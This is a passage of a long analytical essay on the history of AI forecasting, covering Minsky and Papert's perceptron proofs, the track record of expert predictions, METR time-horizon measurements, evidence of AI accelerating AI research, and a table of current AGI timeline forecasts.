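Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) has much stronger evidence than either of the other verdicts because its main results are mathematical proofs. In the perceptrons they studied, each detector receives input from part of an image. An output unit multiplies each detector's signal by a weight, adds the results, and produces a "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

Suppose an image has only two points, each with its own detector, and the perceptron must detect whether an odd number of points are lit. The weights are *a* and *b*, and the threshold is *t*.

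1. If neither point is lit, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* cannot be negative.
2. If only one point is lit, the answer must be "yes", so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*.
3. If both are lit, the answer must be "no", so *a* + *b* cannot be greater than *t*.

The second condition makes *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is not negative. This contradicts the third condition, so no weights will work, however long anyone trains the perceptron. Minsky and Papert proved that, for an image of any size, at least one detector would have to take input from every point.

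Adding a layer solves the problem. One intermediate unit can respond when at least one point is lit, and another when both are. The output unit then outputs "yes" if the first responds and the second does not. Researchers in the 1960s knew that networks with more layers could solve such problems, but they had no good way to train them. A program can correct an output unit by comparing its output with the right answer, but it has no right answers for the intermediate units.

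Minsky and Papert's intuition that extra layers would lead nowhere was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called *backpropagation* could train the intermediate units. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth response, so a program can use calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the final error, then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Paul Werbos had proposed using the method for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but his proposal had attracted little attention.

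Many people blame *Perceptrons* for the decline in neural-network research. Minsky and Papert denied this in their 1988 edition, arguing that progress had almost stopped before the book appeared because researchers lacked an adequate theory. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but some groups had already turned to other approaches. In 1966, the Stanford Research Institute, which had built neural-network machines in the early 1960s, began a robot project based mainly on symbolic reasoning.

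Some research continued after 1969. In 1972 Lighthill mentioned current work on neural networks for memory and classification, and treated it as a legitimate part of brain research. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan published a multilayer network that could recognise simple shapes. The book probably deepened a decline that had already begun, particularly among people who took a proof about single-layer networks as a verdict on neural networks in general.

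When interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s, outsiders still found them hard to judge. Lam conceded in 1990 that they might be more useful than he had thought, but doubted that they could do everything their supporters claimed. For the next two decades, other methods often matched or beat them. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

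Training that network took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations. One of the fastest computers of 1969, at about 10 million calculations a second, would have needed about 1,600 years. So even researchers who knew about backpropagation in 1969 could not have shown what it would achieve with that much data and computing power. The pessimism of the 1970s may have delayed smaller successes, such as reading handwritten digits, but slow computers would have delayed the larger ones anyway.

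### Telling a stalled method from an unreachable goal

The reviewers had good reasons to be severe. Public money was limited, and the methods they criticised did fail to do what their supporters had promised. Lam also defended using an outsider like Lighthill, because officials have to decide and insiders are often arguing for their own budgets. ALPAC's advice cost the American government little in the short run, because even perfect machine translation could have saved it no more than about $13 million a year at the time, and no such system was close.

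Repeated tests could have shown whether the methods had stalled. ALPAC measured the quality of machine translation carefully, but essentially at one date. Someone could have set aside a group of Russian articles in 1956, kept them from the programmers, and tested each new program on them for ten years. If errors had kept falling as the dictionaries and grammars grew, there would have been a case for continuing. If a dictionary ten times larger had removed hardly any errors, researchers would have needed a different method.

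Reviewers could also have asked whether different programs were failing for the same reason. Bar-Hillel and Yngve both found that translation programs lacked knowledge of what the words were about. Lighthill saw the same problem in conversation programs, which needed detailed knowledge even to discuss a table of toy blocks. This shared problem was strong evidence against methods with no practical way to acquire such knowledge. It also showed that a better method would have to provide that knowledge, so reviewers could have looked for people trying to do this, including the few working on machines that learned from examples.

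The failure of several methods is weak evidence that no method will work. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a goal is unreachable, and that if it is reachable, each new method still has a 90 percent chance of failing. Three independent methods would then all fail about 73 percent of the time even if the goal were reachable, so three failures should raise our estimate that it is unreachable only from 10 to about 13 percent. If the methods share a weakness, as the early translation programs did, their failures are even weaker evidence.

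To show that a goal is unreachable, a critic needs an argument that covers every possible method. Physicists can reject any design for a perpetual motion machine without building it, because conservation of energy applies to all of them. Minsky and Papert had such an argument for single-layer perceptrons. Nobody had one for machine translation or general intelligence, and the fact that people can translate and think was good reason to doubt that anyone would find one.

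## How well experts have dated breakthroughs

Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000, but many other experts have put dates on breakthroughs. Enough of those dates have passed that we can check how accurate the predictions were. The most famous errors include both predictions that were too optimistic and ones that were too pessimistic.

### Three famous errors

Herbert Simon, who helped program the Logic Theorist, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Simon was therefore predicting such machines by 1980, and he was badly wrong.

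Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because the same passage says that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This argument is only partly convincing, because in economics people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than elsewhere. Simon's remark about jobs therefore does not limit his claim about what machines would be able to do.

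Wilbur Wright made the opposite mistake. In a 1908 speech in Paris, he confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. The only evidence for the remark is Wilbur's later recollection, and in another account he recalled saying that people would not fly in his lifetime. He made the prediction after a disappointing summer of gliding, a few months before the wind-tunnel tests that gave the brothers reliable figures for lift.

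In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Times printed the remark the next day. Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago.

Rutherford gave no date, and he was right about the method he had been discussing, firing protons at atoms. Most of the protons miss, so the process uses far more energy than it releases. But he wrongly extended this judgement to all methods. The physicist Leo Szilard read the report and soon thought of another method. If a nucleus released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would keep itself going.

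### The "no fire alarm" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used Wright's remark in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that people should not wait for experts to agree that AGI is near before they prepare for it, because the experts may see no sign of it until very late.

Yudkowsky compared this with a psychology experiment from the 1960s, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm prevents this because everyone hears it and knows that leaving is acceptable. Yudkowsky expected no such signal for AGI. He thought researchers would keep struggling with the limits of their own systems, and each would take the others' calm as a reason to stay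 calm.

Yudkowsky also described asking a conference panel to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. The panellists had been confident that AGI was decades away, but only two of them answered, both hesitantly. He reasoned that if experts can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years, their confidence about the next few decades deserves little weight.

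One objection is that people selected these anecdotes because the forecasts were so wrong. If 20 experts had each dated 100 breakthroughs, and only 2 percent of their 2,000 forecasts were wildly too late, there would still be 40 stories as striking as Wright's, and nobody retells the forecasts that came true. In 1939 Fermi, Yudkowsky's other main example, called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague pressed him, put the chance at 10 percent. That may not have been a mistake, since events given a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten.

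The anecdotes are enough to show that a breakthrough can surprise the people closest to it. They don't show how often this happens, which determines how much comfort to take from the experts' silence. If we give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and think experts would see it coming 70 percent of the time, their silence should lower our estimate to about 3 percent. If they would see it coming only 20 percent of the time, our estimate should fall only to about 8 percent. (Both figures assume that experts rarely raise false alarms.)

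### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

To find out how often experts are wrong, researchers need forecasts that weren't chosen for how they turned out. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

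The forecast dates for AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Forecasters most often chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead, in 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39 percent). Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those forecasts fell within five years of the expected death.

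Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly at predicting AI. Research on expertise finds that people develop good judgement when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A person forecasting the first human-level AI has neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that nobody can schedule new insights, although project managers can schedule hard work fairly well. Many forecasters had extrapolated the growth of computing power without showing that AI needed no new insights.

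The researchers concluded that expertise added nothing to these forecasts, but their data support a weaker claim. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, but most of the predicted dates still lay in the future, so the researchers couldn't yet compare how accurate the answers were. Some of the non-experts may have been repeating what experts had told them.

Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent AI forecasts had the same flaws as the fifteen that had already failed, because those fifteen looked much like the whole set. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this argument is mistaken, because forecasts that have already failed are disproportionately ones that predicted a short wait.

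Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2005, three of the nine forecasts have failed: two 10-year forecasts and one 20-year forecast. The failed forecasts average 13 years, compared with 20 for all nine, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. If the failed forecasts in a real database look just like the rest, the habits probably did change.

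AI Impacts then compared forecasts from before and after 2000 and found very similar distributions. This is some evidence, but not proof, that forecasters were ignoring what had happened in the meantime. If the annual chance of success is constant, a sensible forecaster will keep giving the same number of years until the goal is met.

### Who the early optimists were

The database contained only six forecasts from before 1980, and all six predicted a wait shorter than the 30-year median. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been 1 in 64.

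However, a survey from the same period suggests that researchers then were no more optimistic than their successors. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled computer scientists working in or near the field. (He reported polling 67 people, while AI Impacts counts 63 respondents.) According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. AI Impacts compared the median answer, 50 years, with those of ten surveys since 2005, and only two had a longer median. Michie's median is imprecise because his poll offered no choices between 20 and 50 years.

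Their answers are also striking because surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and the original forecasts, and concluded that some of the field's founders had been far too optimistic but that later writers exaggerated how common this was. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and credited a Stanford robot with abilities it did not have.

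Others were sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth meeting, but in the early 1960s he thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, to be more hopeful. When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

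Most early papers on AI contained no forecast, so people who expected slow progress may not have written that down. The field also didn't keep repeating its early mistake of expecting progress too soon. Muehlhauser knew of only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and he thought the 1980s boom was mostly about selling expert systems.

He also found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the database came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Conclusions about "experts" drawn from this database may therefore apply mainly to a few social circles.

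In the 1960s, it would have been hard to know whose predictions about AI to believe. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged that the Dartmouth scientists should, by any reasonable standard, have been much more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, but that Dreyfus turned out to be more reliable.

### Forecasts of other technologies

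Researchers have also checked forecasts of technology in general. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel grade the list in 2002 and reported that fewer than half had happened in time, though about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) graded 1990s forecasts of military technology for about 2020 and scored them at roughly 76 percent overall. They too found that forecasts about handling information had done better than those about physical effects.

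Such hit rates are hard to judge because they depend on how difficult the predictions were. In 2022 Arb Research, a small research consultancy, graded predictions from the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, mostly for dates at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35 percent. But their correct predictions varied in difficulty. One of Asimov's, made in 1964, was that people would read documents and books on their telephone screens, while some of Heinlein's were that there would be no time travel.

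Grading old predictions also takes judgement. Heinlein predicted that a giant "electronic brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb's graders first marked this correct because of autopilots, then accepted a reader's objection and changed the grade to ambiguous.

Lists of predicted inventions can also make forecasters look more optimistic than they were. A predicted invention that doesn't arrive counts against the forecaster, but the list leaves out inventions that arrived without anyone predicting them. To test for a bias in timing, researchers have to compare predicted dates with actual ones.

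In 2013, Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues compared past technology forecasts with what happened, and found that forecasters were about as likely to expect a technology too early as too late. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, as were those based on quantitative methods such as extrapolating a trend. Expert judgement was better for predicting whether something would happen at all, while quantitative methods were better for predicting when.

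### AI forecasts that have come due

In the 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans. Scott Alexander graded the median answers for Asterisk in 2023 and counted six that were too early and six that were too late. The only result outside the researchers' 90 percent range was AI's continued failure to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

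A new panel answered the same questions in 2022 and did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before the panel's median dates and none after. Some had already been reached when the panel answered. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the panel expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, reached five more milestones that the panel had expected to be four to ten years away.

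The count of nine early milestones and no late ones exaggerates the bias. Alexander graded the answers in 2023, and the panel's earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late yet. The panel's probabilities are a fairer test. The panel had given eight of the 32 milestones less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as they did. If its probabilities had been accurate, we would expect this for at most about three.

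Alexander suggests that respondents partly pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had used only the evidence and the evidence had not changed. The 2022 panel was also poor at predicting the order of milestones, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order.

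By contrast, forecasts about mathematics moved earlier. The 2016 panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected it in 2037.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in particular risks, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

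| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. The domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

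Over all 38 questions, the individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat the rule. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which are easy to predict from a trend, so the results are a poor guide to how well people can forecast sudden breakthroughs.

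Experts continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The five-year gap may overstate the error, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader commented. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

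To track progress, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the panel's spring 2026 survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

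Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. He suggests that reading the company heads' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. He counts his own March 2025 forecasts among those that were too slow.

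*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Two of its writers checked its predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent (Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). At 75 percent, events that take a year in the scenario would take 16 months.

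### How wide a forecast should be

A forecast's range should be at least wide enough to allow for arbitrary effects such as the wording of a question. In the 2016 survey, the median date for human-level AI was 2061 when researchers were asked about all tasks and 2138 when they were asked about all occupations. The change of wording lengthened the median wait from 45 years to 122.

If we treat that factor as a typical error in either direction, someone whose best guess is 20 years should give even odds that the breakthrough will come between about 7 and 54 years from now, with a one in four chance that it comes sooner and the same chance that it comes later. This rule of thumb rests on one survey, but it would have helped Simon, who would have given a one in four chance that machines would still be unable to do all human work in 2014. It would not have prepared Wright, who forecast fifty years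 and succeeded within two, so the range may need to be wider.

Narrower forecasts have a poor record. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that if anyone built a useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That range, 13 to 30 years, ended in 1989. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for a machine more intelligent than any person to 1994, give or take ten years.

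### Whether to move the date

There is no good case for correcting all technology forecasts in the same direction. Fye and her colleagues found errors in both directions, and the same people who underestimated AI overestimated clean hydrogen. Simon's excessive optimism is a weak reason to push today's AI forecasts later, since many of his contemporaries did not share it.

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores over the next year or two do seem to need correcting. Since 2022, superforecasters, the public and most experts have predicted slower progress than actually occurred, so it makes sense to expect results sooner than they do. Predictions from the heads of AI companies need a smaller correction, toward later dates. But all this evidence comes from the same few years of rapid progress, so it could quickly go out of date if progress slowed.

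It's much less clear that the correction should extend to AGI. Test scores can rise faster than expected without AGI getting closer at the same rate, and a forecaster can predict the inputs well but still get the date wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation AGI would need and when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of her assumptions held up well but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Nobody can confirm the judgement about the date until AGI arrives.

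We also can't just trust whoever has forecast best so far. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters did not favour either side. More of the tournament's questions can be answered in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the domain experts 9 percent.

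## What the evidence says about general machine intelligence

Some people see no need to forecast AGI because they think it has already arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that it had, taking "general" to mean broad. Huang and Brockman said the same in September 2026 without giving a definition. The broad definition is defensible, and anyone who accepts it can call the field a success.

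Davidson's definition, which covers virtually every cognitive task, is much harder to meet. A system that met it could replace the AI companies' own researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), however, Anthropic staff told METR in the autumn of 2026 that research there advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous AI work. By definitions like Davidson's, general machine intelligence has not yet arrived, so its arrival is still something to forecast.

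### The historical case for a long wait

Ambitious goals have usually taken many decades. Davidson's successful examples took a median of 75 years, and famous mathematical conjectures, counting those still open, take a median of 117. If AGI is like a conjecture with a constant 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, the 70 years already spent on it do not shorten the remaining wait. It would have a 5.7 percent chance of arriving in the next ten years, and the median wait from today would be 117 years.

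New approaches have also matured slowly. Multilayer neural networks had a workable training method in 1986 but took another 26 years to win a major image-recognition contest, in 2012. If language models lack something essential that more training will not supply, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, then AGI depends on an approach that researchers have yet to find. Even if they found it tomorrow, it would not mature until the 2050s if it took as long as neural networks did.

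Optimists have been wrong before. Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1980, and like today's optimists, he could point to real achievements. In Michie's 1972 poll, 59 percent of the computer scientists expected computers with adult human intelligence within 50 years, or by 2022.

Finally, an invention changes little until people use it. The 13 products that Gross and colleagues studied took at least 20 years to go from prototype to wide use. If AGI spread no faster, a first system built in 2035 would not be in wide use before 2055.

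### Replies to the historical case

A year of AI research now contains far more work than a year in the 1960s did. If the number of researchers has grown by 11 percent a year since 1956, about 77 percent of all AI research has happened since 2012. Spending on the largest training runs has grown even faster, roughly 200-fold between 2020 and 2024. Counting AI as a 70-year effort gives the decades when little research was done the same weight as recent ones.

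This growth also weakens the argument that new approaches mature slowly. Neural networks could not mature until large data sets and fast computers existed, but a new approach would have both from the start. OpenAI released its first GPT language model in 2018, and seven years later AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A new approach could advance as quickly, but one example does not show that seven years is typical, and a very different approach might need different chips and software.

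A long wait can even be a reason to expect success soon, if AGI resembles the projects that people eventually finished. Six of Davidson's 11 successes took more than 70 years, and two of those six, particle physics and electrification, were complete by year 80. That would suggest a 33 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years. This figure is much too high, because the list leaves out failures and six cases are few. The conjectures gave 5.7 percent for the same period, so estimates can differ widely depending on the historical comparison used.

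Forecasters have been too optimistic about AI in the past, but since 2022 they have mostly underestimated its progress. In autumn 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude produced their proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks on the proof by 27 November 2026, all successful. Under a strict reading of the forecast, the proof might still not count as AI solving the problem, because a mathematician was involved.

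Slow adoption would delay AGI's effects, but it wouldn't affect when somebody builds the first system. Adoption has also been quick so far. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covered.

After these replies, the historical case is still a good reason to start with a low probability. But the replies show that this starting point is rough, so a lot depends on direct measurements of what AI can do.

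### Task horizons

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to how long the tasks took people. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. The horizon therefore grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months.

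The highest values are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that take people longer than a day or two. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to fit a curve that locates the model's limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns against relying on any value above 16 hours.

The horizon also depends on how often the AI has to succeed. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, its 50 percent horizon was about 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The uncertainty range for the first figure extended past 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited data.

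No particular horizon would mean that AGI had arrived. If we choose a working year, about 2,000 hours, AI would have to double its horizon seven times from 16 hours, which at the recent pace would happen by late 2028. But a computer can score most of METR's tasks, and an AI that could complete year-long tasks of that kind might still fail at work where nobody has defined success in advance.

### Real research tasks

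Inside AI companies, the tasks that AI can complete reliably appear to be much shorter than benchmark projections suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026 on how often AI succeeded at tasks their staff gave it. AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Projections from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools.

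Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If a specialist is ten times faster, the choice of whom to time explains a factor of ten in the 33-fold difference, leaving a real gap of about threefold.

Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. A gap between real-world and benchmark horizons by itself only delays progress, because exponential growth closes it. AI would go from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a working year in just under five years if its horizon doubled every four and a half months, but would need 13 years if it doubled once a year.

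Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, though. The tasks also changed over time, unlike METR's. People tend to give harder work to better tools, so the success rate on half-hour tasks could stay flat while the AI improved. An outsider would need a fixed sample of real research tasks to separate improvement in the AI from changes in the tasks.

### Two tests that AI has nearly finished

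Some tests have a maximum score, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard software. With software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, it scored 99.9 percent.

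FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematical problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra had scored 97.6 percent by September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors that affected 42 percent of FrontierMath problems.

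Full marks on these tests do not amount to AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and a mathematician who can solve every FrontierMath problem still needs other abilities to run a laboratory or look after a patient. But the scores rule out the view that neural networks would stall on unfamiliar puzzles or hard mathematics, and anyone who held it should now give more weight to the possibility that the current approach leads to AGI.

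### AI's contribution to AI research

If AI can do AI research, progress may speed up, so it matters how much of that research AI already does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Staff with access to the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

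METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's gain. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Higher code output can also mislead. If a researcher spends half her time writing code and the rest of her work gets no faster, even instant coding can only double her results. Readers raised this limit in response to an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa of Anthropic's code output.

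METR therefore looked for acceleration in the models themselves. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

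METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

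There are several reasons for caution. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR thought that progress might have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look faster. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs.

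Outsiders also can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could help others go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

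Unlike the time horizon, this measure has an official threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold is crossed when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

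But reaching that threshold would not by itself mean AGI is close, because the threshold measures only the speed of progress. If AGI was 100 years away at the old pace, doubling the pace leaves 50 years. The wait would be much shorter than that only if progress kept accelerating. If the next year's worth of progress took six months, the one after that took three, and the time kept halving, any amount of progress would fit within 12 months. Cotra similarly warns that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

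The halving cannot continue for ever, because experiments take time to run and companies take time to build data centres. The important question is whether it stops before or after AGI. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree about AGI by decades, partly because they define it differently. The table compares seven forecasts. The first two come from the survey by Grace and colleagues, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines them into the third. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The dates for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026. The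 last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

| Forecasters | Date | What AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
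| The same researchers, combined | Autumn 2023 | Either of the above | 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073, 80% by 2103 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | Pass a typed Turing test and school-level exams, and play an old video game | August 2028 |
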